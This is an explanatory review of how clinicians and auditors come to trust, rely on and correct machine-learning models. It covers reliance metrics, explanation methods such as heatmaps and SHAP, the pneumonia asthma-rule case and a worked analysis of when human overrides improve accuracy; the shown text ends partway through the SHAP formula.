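# Human trust in machine learning and the ability to correct it, in medical diagnosis and financial auditing

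## Trust, reliance and correction: the terms, the measures and the two professions

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose rules are learned from examples rather than written by a programmer. Hospitals use such models to help read scans and suggest diagnoses, and audit firms use them to help examine companies' accounts. In both professions a qualified person still makes the final decision and is legally responsible for it. That person often cannot trace how the model reached its output, because a neural network (the usual kind of model for images and text) passes its input through millions or billions of learned numbers. Researchers in explainable AI, or XAI, have developed methods that partly explain why a model gave a particular output. They hope that people who understand the reasons will trust the model about as much as they should, and will catch and correct more of its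 errors. Tests of this need to distinguish between trusting a model, acting on its output and checking that output, because people do not always act on the output of a model they trust, or check an output before acting on it.

### What the tools give their users

A diagnostic model may give a radiologist a score for how likely a chest X-ray is to show pneumonia, or draw an outline around a suspicious spot. Other models estimate a quantity. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested one that estimates the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head, in bands of about two weeks. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can write a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, from a description of those symptoms.

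An auditor examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or fraud large enough to mislead the people who use them. As part of this work, the auditor searches journal entries, the individual records from which a company builds its accounts. *AI in audit* (2025), published by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), describes an imaginary but realistic tool for this search. A model rates each entry by how unusual it is compared with the rest, the software combines that rating with the results of some fixed rules, and the audit team must follow up every entry that scores above a threshold. The fixed rules help catch entries the model may miss. For example, if a company's staff always post a certain transaction to a strange account, the model may miss it because it is not unusual for that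 company.

Audit firms also want models that produce an independent estimate of a value. A bank, for instance, must set aside an allowance for loans that its borrowers will not repay. *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft, describes an experiment in which the audit firm's own AI system supplies evidence that a bank's allowance is too low, and auditors must weigh that evidence against management's figure. Newer tools handle more of the ordinary work of an audit. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) covers language models that research, summarise and draft, and agentic systems, which carry out a series of steps towards a goal with some autonomy.

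### How the two settings differ

Clinicians often find out later whether a diagnosis was right, from a biopsy, an operation or the course of the illness. Auditors have much less to go on, because a misstatement they miss may never come to light. Estimates are even harder to check because, as *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* points out, they have no objectively correct answer and offer little timely feedback. Even heavy loan losses two years later would not prove that the allowance was unreasonable when the auditor accepted it. Auditors therefore have few results from which to learn when to trust a tool. Researchers have the same difficulty, because they can score a radiologist against a biopsy, but the experiment on loan losses had to use the size of the adjustment that each auditor proposed.

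In an audit, management also has an interest in the answer, because it prepared the figures and may gain from them, whereas a patient seldom gains from a wrong diagnosis. An auditor may have to defend an unwelcome adjustment to the client after siding with the tool, or explain to an inspector why they sided with the client. Either defence depends on the audit file. The FRC suggests that the file should describe what the tool does, why the team thought it suitable and how the team made sure the input data were complete and accurate. It should normally also give the version number. Clinicians keep records too, but a doctor who doubts a model's finding can often order another test without first writing an argument against the model.

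### Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour

In most of this research, trust means a person's attitude that a system will help them reach their goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Reliance is behaviour, the extent to which the person's decision follows the system's output. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a bank adviser. A customer may distrust the adviser but still follow the advice because it seems the best option available, which is reliance without trust. The same customer might also trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation.

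The experiment in that paper produced a similar split between trust and reliance. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with a model's advice. About half of them also saw which words had most influenced the model. The two groups rated their trust in the model almost equally on a seven-point scale, at 4.45 without the highlighted words and 4.40 with them. Yet people who saw the words accepted correct advice in 39% of the cases they had first got wrong, against 30% in the other group. That difference is only just significant (p = 0.05), but the trust scores alone would not have shown it.

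Other work finds the two loosely linked. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's own ratings of how far they relied on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied on the AI systems more, largely because they found the experts harder to approach. If most doctors at a hospital say in a survey that they trust a tool, that is therefore weak evidence about how often they follow it, and no evidence that they follow it in the right cases.

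### Following too much and following too little

Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong or when its output is worse than the person's own judgement. Under-reliance means rejecting the system when it is right or when its output is better than the person's own judgement. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

All of these terms describe results, while automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies that may contribute to them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output instead of doing one's own checking. It can lead to over-reliance, but so can checking carefully and being persuaded by a plausible wrong answer. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to give advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022)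 defines it for auditors by comparison with otherwise identical human advice. This comparison matters because an auditor who ignores a model may ignore all advice. According to *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, some regulators have warned that auditors will rely too heavily on advanced technology, while regulators have also criticised auditors for making too little use of human specialists.

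Some mistakes fit neither heading. The FRC's 2026 guidance distinguishes a deficient output from the misuse of a sound one. Suppose a tool checks contracts for leases and summarises the lease clauses correctly. An auditor who takes this for a summary of the whole contract has misused a sound output.

### Override, repair and withdrawal

People can correct a model at three levels. In an override, one person rejects or changes the output in a single case. Model repair is a change to the model, its data or its rules of use that removes a fault across a class of cases. Withdrawal takes the tool out of use. Correctability is the degree to which people can detect errors and correct them by any of these means, and it is a property of the people and the tool together.

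Which level fits depends on the kind of error. Some errors are random, with no pattern that a user could learn to recognise. Schemmer and colleagues note that if all of a model's errors were random, the best policy would be to follow either the person or the model, whichever is right more often on average. Other errors are systematic, meaning that the model gets a certain sort of case wrong in the same way every time. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a screening tool trained on data from an outbreak of dengue fever. In ordinary times the tool may diagnose dengue too often and miss influenza and the common cold. A doctor who notices can override it patient by patient, but the next doctor will meet the same fault until someone retrains the model or restricts its use.

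In the FRC's journal-entry example, an audit team starts by checking individual entries and comes to suspect a systematic error. The tool marks a group of entries as high risk because their values are uncommon for entries with that description posted at that time. The team finds that the values are correct, so it suspects a problem with the other entries that have the same description, which the tool had treated as normal. It checks those too and finds that someone had recorded the wrong description for genuine transactions. If the team had only cleared each marked entry, it would have had no reason to check the unmarked ones. The example is a regulator's illustration, not an observed audit, so it shows how a correction could happen but not how often corrections do happen.

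Individual users usually cannot repair or withdraw a model themselves. In the same example, the firm freezes the model before release so that it does not keep learning during live audits, and the audit software allows only the latest approved version. The FRC expects firms to record when they approved and retired each version. A firm that buys its tool from a supplier may be unable to obtain the full development history, and most hospitals that buy a diagnostic model probably face much the same problem. A clinician or auditor who spots a systematic error then has to report it to someone who can repair or withdraw the model.

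### Kinds of explanation

In this research, "explanation" covers anything shown to a user about why a model gave an output. The main kinds differ in how closely they reflect the model's actual calculation.

An interpretable model needs no separate explanation because a person can follow its calculation. One example is a risk score that adds points for age, blood pressure and smoking. For models that nobody can follow in this way, developers add a post hoc explanation, which a second procedure computes after the model has produced its output. The explanation is faithful if it correctly identifies what determined the output, but the procedure does not guarantee this.

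A heatmap colours the parts of an image to which the model's output is most sensitive. Nicolson and colleagues remark that such heatmaps show which region influenced the output but don't identify the feature responsible. For example, a bright patch over the lower lung could reflect a shadow in the tissue or a wire lying across the lung.

Feature attribution gives each input a number for its influence on the output. The best-known methods are SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). SHAP divides the difference between the model's output for a case and its average output among the inputs, using a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the changes. In an audit tool, either method can show that an entry's value and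 posting time did most to make it look unusual. The FRC accepts such methods but notes that they describe the relation between inputs and outputs, not the model's true internal processing. It defines a tool as explainable to the extent that people can understand its behaviour or decisions, even if its inner workings stay opaque.

Other systems show similar past cases. The fetal-age model that Nicolson and colleagues tested compares parts of the new image with parts of images from its training data, and the clinician sees the closest matches with the relevant regions marked. The model uses these comparisons to calculate its estimate, so the explanation is not post hoc. It can still be incomplete, because the full model used 65 reference images, too many to show. Four of them accounted for 42% of its reasoning, and the researchers trimmed the model until four accounted for an average of 80%.

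A written rationale is text, usually from a language model, that gives reasons for an answer. It is the easiest kind of explanation to read and perhaps the hardest to check. The FRC's 2026 guidance lists invented facts, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies among the defects of text from language models, and any of these can occur in a rationale. Even a fluent rationale may have little to do with how the model reached the answer. An explanation of any kind has to meet several conditions before it leads a person to the right correction.

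### Measuring movement towards a model's estimate

When the output is a number, researchers commonly measure reliance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a sonographer first estimates a fetus's gestational age at 24 weeks, sees a model's estimate of 28 and settles on 27. The weight of advice is 3/4, or 0.75. A value of 0 means the person kept their first estimate, and a value of 1 means they adopted the model's. A negative value means they moved away from the model's estimate, and a value above 1 means they went past it.

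The formula can greatly overstate a model's influence when the first estimate and the model's estimate are close together. If the first estimate is 27.5 weeks, the model's is 28 and the final answer is 29, the weight of advice is 3, even though the first two estimates differ by only half a week. Nicolson and colleagues therefore left out cases with a gap of less than a week. The weight of advice measures reliance by the definitions above, although Nicolson and colleagues note that many authors call it a measure of trust.

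A high weight of advice is good only if following the model was justified. Numerical estimates are rarely simply right or wrong, so Nicolson and colleagues check whether the model's estimate was closer to the truth than the person's first estimate. They count moving towards a less accurate model estimate as over-reliance, and failing to move towards a more accurate one as under-reliance. If the true age is 30 weeks, the first estimate 28 and the model's estimate 33, a sonographer who moves to 30 has over-relied by this rule, even though the final estimate is exactly right. The researchers say they are judging whether the move was justified, not whether the final estimate improved, so their percentages for appropriate reliance don't show how often estimates improved.

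### Measuring switches between answers

When the output is a category, such as fracture or no fracture, Schemmer and colleagues have people answer alone, then see the advice and answer again. They count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right, which leaves four possible outcomes.

| First answer | Model's advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
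| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct reliance on the model |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Over-reliance |

Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's advice, out of those where their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept their first answer, out of those where it was right and the advice was wrong. Someone who always chose correctly would score 1 on both. When there are more than two possible answers, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong, and neither ratio includes those cases. For example, the tool in the study by von Felten and colleagues distinguished colds, influenza and dengue, so a person could answer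 influenza and receive the advice dengue when the patient had a cold.

Suppose a clinician checks 100 X-rays for a fracture and initially disagrees with the model on 30. In 20 of these, the clinician is wrong and the model is right. The clinician switches to the model's answer in 15 of them, which gives a relative AI reliance of 0.75. In the other 10, the clinician is right and the model is wrong. The clinician keeps the right answer in 4 of them, which gives a relative self-reliance of 0.40. Overall, the advice corrects 15 mistakes and introduces 6, a net gain of 9 correct cases.

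Now suppose that the clinician and the model agreed on the remaining 70 X-rays, 62 of them correctly, and that the clinician kept those answers. The final answer then matches the model's in 91 cases out of 100. In 70 of those 91, the clinician had given the same answer before seeing any advice, so the high match rate does not show near-total deference. Agreement alone cannot show reliance because it combines these cases with the 21 in which the clinician switched to the model's answer.

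Many studies nevertheless count this way. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found 10 that judged reliance by comparing the advice with the final answer, ignoring the first answer. In the example, that method counts the clinician as following correct advice in 77 of 82 cases, or 94%, while the ratio above gives 75%. It also counts 14 of the 18 cases in which the model was wrong as over-reliance, including 8 in which the clinician and the model had made the same mistake independently.

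### Following the model in the right cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) objects that the four-outcome scheme can lead to contradictory conclusions because it judges each case by whether the advice proved right. The X-ray example contains such a contradiction. The clinician alone gets 72 cases right, the model alone gets 82, and the two together get 81. The clinician would have done better by always accepting the advice, and so seems to have relied on it too little. But of the final errors in the disputed cases, 6 came from over-reliance and 5 from under-reliance, which suggests that the clinician relied on it too much.

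Guo and colleagues resolve this by measuring separately how often a person follows the model and how well the person chooses when to follow it. Their reliance level is the probability that the person follows the model when the two disagree. The first clinician did so in 21 of 30 cases, a reliance level of 0.70. A second clinician could also have followed the model in 21 of those cases, including all 20 in which it was right, and given 29 correct answers instead of 19. The first clinician's main problem is therefore telling good advice from bad.

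To put figures on this, the framework does not demand perfect hindsight. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely the person and the model each are to be right, given the information available in each case. Let R be that ideal decision-maker's expected score, Rm the expected score of one who chooses equally well but must follow the model as often as the real person did, and B the real person's score. Δ is the amount by which R exceeds the score from always following the better of the two, person or model. Then:

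reliance loss = (R − Rm) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rm − B) / Δ

The two losses call for different remedies. If people misjudge how accurate a model is overall, giving them its accuracy on test data may be enough. If they know its accuracy but follow its advice in the wrong cases, they may need better incentives, a prompt to think before accepting the advice, or a better display of information, possibly including explanations. The approach also has the practical advantage of giving little weight to a wrong choice between two answers that were about equally likely to be correct.

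All of these measures need a first answer given without the model, which ordinary work does not always provide. A radiologist who opens a scan with the model's marks already on it, for example, has no first answer to record. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used the two-step procedure, at least in part, and that 20 used lay participants. The switching ratios also need a known right answer. An experimenter can supply one by planting a false journal entry, but cannot do so for a bank's loan-loss allowance. In that case, a study can measure how far auditors moved towards the model's figure, but not whether they should have.

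## How knowing a model's reasons could help a person correct it

A doctor who sees only a model's answer can compare it with their own, but if the two differ, the answer alone gives little clue to which is wrong. A doctor who also sees the model's reasons can judge whether they are good reasons. This is the main argument for explanations as an aid to correction, and it works only if six conditions all hold:

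1. The explanation is faithful.
2. The user understands it.
3. The fault shows in it.
4. The user knows enough to recognise it as a fault.
5. The user has the time and authority to act.
6. The correction is right.

The conditions form a chain, so small weaknesses compound. If each held nine times out of ten, given that the earlier ones held, all six would hold only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). General frameworks for overseeing AI include similar conditions. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) ask whether overseers have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly, and then whether they are able to intervene and have a workable way to do so.

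### The asthma rule in a pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived, so 0.5 is chance. But another program in the project, which learned readable rules, had produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

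Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had treated asthma as a sign of low risk when deciding whom to send home, it would have denied these patients the care that lowered their risk.

The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct the network for asthma, such as retraining it without asthma patients, but could not tell what other dangerous patterns it had learned. They therefore chose logistic regression, although it was less accurate.

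Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on the records of 9,847 pneumonia patients and tested it on 4,352 more. The model adds up a separate score for each feature of the patient and for a few pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g converts it to log odds, and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a grid of scores for two features together. These curves and grids make up the whole calculation, and anyone can plot them. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 for random forests, a standard method that is hard to interpret.

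The new model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but this time people had what they needed to correct it. The asthma graph was faithful to the model because it was part of the calculation. It was easy to understand, since a lower score means a lower risk, and it showed the error separately from the effects of other factors. Doctors could recognize the error because they know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The researchers could also edit the model, either by setting the asthma score to zero or by redrawing the graph so that asthma raised the risk.

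The sixth condition is the least secure in this case because the records give little basis for deciding how high the new score should be. They contain too little about asthma patients who went without intensive care, and Caruana (2017) notes in later lecture slides that collecting the right data would be unethical.

The readable model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s rule-learning program had produced no rule about chest pain, so the original team had no warning of that problem. The case is good evidence that developers can find and repair a systematic error by reading a model before release, but much weaker evidence of what a doctor could do with one patient and a few minutes to decide.

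### The reason for a flag in a journal test

In a similar example from the FRC about auditing journal entries, the audit team uses the stated reason for a flag to find incorrectly described entries that the tool had missed.

In this example, the firm's method helps the team meet the conditions. The team must consider why the tool marked an item before deciding what evidence to seek, and must understand why it was reasonable for the item to look unusual. It must also watch for signs that the tool's ratings are systematically flawed for this client. An explanation from SHAP or LIME may not be fully faithful to the model, but that matters little here because the team uses it only as a lead before checking the entries directly. The team widens its own search without changing the model. It concludes that none of the entries is fraudulent and records why it thinks the wrong descriptions are confined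 to that group.

The example is invented, so it is not evidence of how audit teams reason. A real team under pressure might have stopped once it confirmed that the values of the marked entries were correct.

### Where the chain can break

A model's written explanation is often unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't give the real reasons for the answer. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave three commercial language models 100 medical exam questions and added a hint naming a wrong option. The models chose the hinted option in 74% to 85% of cases, although they had answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly without hints. Two of them almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and the third did so about half the time. A doctor reading these explanations would usually find medical arguments for an answer that the hint had strongly influenced.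 Even a correct answer doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. On 150 exam questions, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that explanations of correct answers were often less faithful than explanations of wrong ones.

Even a faithful explanation can mislead someone who misunderstands it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a doctor who sees a SHAP value of −0.22 for the age of a 43-year-old patient. These values can differ widely between patients who are almost alike, but the doctor may assume that similar patients of about that age have similar values.

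A simpler explanation method can also mislead. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) explained a cancer-risk tool by showing how a patient's predicted risk would change if one feature took a healthy baseline value. For a fictitious 65-year-old smoker with a predicted risk of 31.9%, the changes were 30.8 percentage points for difficulty swallowing, 28.7 for age and 22.1 for indigestion. These add up to 81.6 points, far more than the whole risk, because the features reinforce one another and removing any of them removes most of the risk. A reader who mistook the figures for shares of the total would badly misjudge the patient. Medical students and members of the public still rated the text version of this method easier to understand than SHAP charts.

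*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two heatmaps over the same photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a flute. The heatmaps look almost identical, so if the model had answered "flute", the heatmap would have given the viewer no sign of the mistake.

The fourth condition can fail even for someone who knows the data well, because a pattern may be a fault for one purpose and not for another. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired pneumonia model is a good one for a health insurer. An insurer wants to predict deaths under the care patients usually receive, and asthma patients do die less often under that care. The asthma score is dangerous when used to decide treatment, but a person will see this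 only if they ask what the model is for.

Time and authority depend mostly on the employer. Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. In their example, a radiologist can override a single output, but a governance committee decides whether to limit the tool to certain patients, and a clinical lead decides whether to suspend it. The overseer's motives also matter. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four requirements for an effective overseer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) gives them as causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A clinician might see a fault, have the power to correct it and still let it pass at the end of a long shift.

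Finally, a person who acts on a real fault in a model's reasons can make the result worse. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes a correct answer with faulty reasons as "right for the wrong reason". For example, a model may diagnose a tumour correctly while its heatmap highlights an artefact outside the organ. A doctor who rejects the diagnosis because of the heatmap then replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Repairing a model can also backfire. Caruana and colleagues note that if developers drop a feature and retrain the model, the scores of correlated features change too, so the fault may return through those features.

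### When overriding pays

Suppose that a model is right in a share p of cases. A reviewer overrides a share d of its wrong outputs and a share f of its right ones. As a share of all cases, the reviewer fixes d(1 − p) and spoils fp. Overriding therefore raises accuracy only if

d(1 − p) > fp

If a model is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer corrects half of its errors but also overturns a tenth of its right answers, then in 100 cases the reviewer fixes 5 of the 10 errors and spoils 9 of the 90 right answers. Accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. To break even, the reviewer could overturn no more than 5 of the 90 right answers, or about 5.6%.

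The inequality assumes that overriding a wrong output always gives the right answer. That is true when there are only two possible answers, such as fracture or no fracture, but not when a doctor must choose among many diagnoses. In an example from Fok and Weld, two people classify images into 1,000 categories with a model that is right only 10% of the time, and its explanations let both tell perfectly when it is right. One person is 80% accurate alone and reaches 82% with the model, while the other is 50% accurate alone and reaches 55%, because they replace half of the model's errors with their own. If overriding a wrong output gives the right answer only a share s of the time, the condition becomes ds(1 − p) > fp. With s = 0.8, the reviewer in the earlier example could overturn only 4.4% of the right answers.

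Both versions also treat all mistakes as equally serious. If leaving a wrong output in place did more than 1.8 times as much harm as making a right one wrong, the first reviewer's 5 corrections would outweigh the 9 errors the reviewer introduced.

Dividing the first inequality by f(1 − p) shows how discerning a reviewer has to be:

d / f > p / (1 − p)

To improve the results, the reviewer must be more likely to override a wrong output than a right one, by a factor greater than the odds that the model is right. For a model with 90% accuracy, that factor must exceed 9, but the reviewer in the example reaches only 5. For a model with 99% accuracy, it must exceed 99. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* notes that developers often build AI systems to make better decisions than human experts. The more accurate a system is, the harder it is for an expert to improve its results by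 overriding it.

An explanation therefore has to help people tell wrong outputs from right ones, which a change in their general level of suspicion will not do. Suppose an explanation makes the reviewer more trusting, so that d falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and f from 0.1 to 0.02. The ratio is still 5, but accuracy rises from 86% to 89.2%. Per 100 cases, the reviewer now fixes only 1 error instead of 5, but spoils 1.8 right answers instead of 9. Fok and Weld raise this possibility about experiments in which people did better with explanations but were much less accurate than the model. The explanations may have only persuaded people to follow the model blindly.

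### Interpretable models or validated ones

Rudin argues that developers should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes work and use interpretable ones instead. A post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly could replace it. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, a user does not know when to distrust it, and someone looking for faults has to examine two models instead of one. An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists fitted a simple model to its scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

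Rudin also denies that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. In Rudin's example, a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. The later pneumonia results fit this claim. But much diagnosis relies on images, which do not come as a list of meaningful features. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) suggests that developers may favour opaque models for images because they expect them to perform better. Rudin accepts that interpretability is harder to define for images but argues that developers can make image models partly interpretable without losing accuracy. Nicolson and colleagues tested an attempt at this, a model that estimates fetal age by comparing parts of an image with reference images.

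A harder problem for Rudin's position is that a readable model may still be too long to read in full. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, each a curve or a grid, which a team of doctors could go through in an afternoon. Caruana and colleagues' second model of the same type, which predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, has more than 4,000. They examined only the six terms that raised the predicted risk most for each of three patients, so they could easily have missed a dangerous pattern that affected other patients.

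In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) doubt that current post hoc explanations will make decisions about individual patients more transparent or less biased. They instead recommend thorough validation, which means testing the model's accuracy on new patients, including some from other hospitals. Later work on medical images supports their doubts. In a study reported in Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, researchers judged heatmaps "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) still lists instability and limited fidelity among the failings of explanation methods.

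Validation can also miss faults such as the asthma rule. The patients in the test data had received the same kind of care as those in the training data, so the rule probably made the model's predictions for them more accurate. Tests at another hospital would confirm the rule if that hospital also sent asthma patients to intensive care. To find the fault, someone had to ask what would happen to asthma patients who were sent home, and being able to read the rule prompted that question. The example suggests that developers should read what they can of a model's general patterns as well as measure its accuracy. It does not refute Ghassemi and colleagues, whose objection concerns decisions about individual patients.

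### The cost of checking

People may also ignore a good explanation because using it is too much work. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking a model's answer against the ease of accepting it. On this view, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier.

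In five studies, 731 people had to find the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI. In the first study, the AI suggested the wrong exit in a fifth of the test mazes. Half the participants saw only its suggestion, and the others also saw its path highlighted in the maze, which ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance on the AI in small and medium mazes but reduced it in the largest (50 by 50 squares). When the path appeared as a written list of turns, people over-relied more than with the highlighted path, and about as much as with no explanation. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

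These mazes meet most of the six conditions by design. A wrong answer always shows as a line through a wall, which anyone can recognise. The studies therefore isolate the effect of effort well, but medical and audit explanations can rarely be checked so clearly.

Fok and Weld argue more generally that explanations improve a decision only to the extent that they help the user verify the answer. They list earlier results for 29 tasks. In the 5 tasks where the explanation allowed verification, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining 3 they did, but people did as well when shown only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published, so the pattern supports their claim less strongly than a successful prediction would.

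On this view, an explanation can help a person check a single answer even if it is unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't give the real cause of the answer. If a language model quotes a clause from a lease, an auditor can compare the quotation with the contract even if the clause didn't produce the model's answer. Faithfulness still matters for repairing the model, because a developer who changes the feature named in an unfaithful explanation may leave the real cause untouched.

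A diagnosis is harder to verify than a quotation. Fok and Weld conjecture that a highlighted path would not help people decide which of three exits is nearest unless they could see the shortest path to each. Similarly, a doctor cannot tell from a rationale supporting pneumonia whether heart failure would fit the findings better. An explanation can help an auditor check the inputs to a bank's loan-loss allowance, but it cannot make the estimate itself verifiable.

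### Technology dominance

The arguments so far take the user's knowledge as given, but the theory of technology dominance predicts that long use of a tool will reduce it. The accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton published the theory in 1998 to explain why large professional firms had adopted the expert systems of the 1980s, an earlier kind of AI, and then largely abandoned them. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) restates and extends the theory.

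The theory predicts that, among people with little or moderate experience, those with the least rely on a system most. More experienced people rely on it when the task is complex, they know the system, and it approaches the problem much as they do. The theory also predicts that reliance improves decisions when the system's expertise matches the user's, but that when the two are mismatched, less expert users are more likely to make bad decisions. Sutton and colleagues suggest that novices put their effort into operating the system instead of thinking about the problem, and come to overestimate their own knowledge. In the long run, users are predicted to lose skill and the profession's knowledge to grow more slowly.

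The theory therefore predicts that the fourth condition will be weakest in the people who rely on a system most. If a reviewer lost skill and caught 25% of errors instead of 50%, the share of right answers they could overturn without adding more errors than they removed would fall from 5.6% to 2.8%. Staff cannot always avoid this risk by declining to use the tool, because firms increasingly require it. The firm in the FRC's example requires it on every audit where the data are good enough and other procedures have not already reduced the risk of misstatement through fraud to an acceptably low level.

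Explanations might slow the decline in users' skills. Sutton and colleagues propose that experienced users lose more skill when a system is opaque, and that novices learn more from systems that show them how the elements of a problem fit together. Even with explanations, experts may gradually stop taking part in decisions they can leave to a system they trust, and so lose practice.

The evidence is strongest for the propositions about reliance. Sutton and colleagues found only one experiment that had set out to test all four together. It supported three but could not test the fourth, familiarity, because every participant reported knowing the system well. An experiment lasting an hour or two cannot test the predictions about lasting loss of skill, which require measuring how well people work without the tool after months or years of using it.

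## Tests on the models themselves: do explanations reveal faults, and can experts repair them?

Researchers can check two of the six conditions without clinicians or auditors: that the explanation is faithful, and that it shows the fault. They usually train a model with a known fault and see whether the explanation reveals it. The result depends on how the software computes the explanation.

### How software computes a heatmap

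An image model receives an X-ray as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, and returns a score, such as the probability of pneumonia. The simplest heatmap shows how much that score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The software runs the image through the network, works back through the layers to find the rate of change for every pixel, and colours the pixels with the largest values:

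heatᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

Here S is the score and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. This rate of change, called the gradient, measures only the effect of very small changes in brightness, so it can be misleading. Suppose the score rises from 0 to 1 as a pixel goes from black to mid-grey, then stays at 1 as the pixel brightens to white. If the pixel is white, making it slightly darker doesn't change the score, so its gradient is 0 even though the score depends on it.

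A method called integrated gradients avoids this problem. It fades the image in from a baseline, often a black image, and adds up the gradients along the way:

heatᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

The baseline is b, and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the full image). The white pixel now gets a value of 1, which is its whole effect on the score.

Grad-CAM takes its gradients at a late layer of the network, where the image has become a coarse grid of detected patterns, so its heatmaps are smooth blobs. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the layers, which gives a crisper picture.

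### How software computes a SHAP attribution

SHAP is commonly used to explain the scores that models give to tabular data, such as payments or laboratory results. Suppose a fraud model's average score is 15 points, and it gives 75 points to a payment of £9,000 to a new recipient. SHAP divides the 60-point difference between the amount and the recipient. To do this, it estimates the model's average score when only some of the payment's details are kept and the rest are filled in from other payments.

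| Known facts | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| Amount only | 35 |
| New recipient only | 25 |
| Both | 75 |

If the software adds the amount first, the score rises by 20 points, and the recipient then adds 40. In the opposite order, the recipient adds 10 and the amount adds 50. SHAP averages the two orders, giving 35 points to the amount and 25 to the recipient. For n features the formula is

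φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

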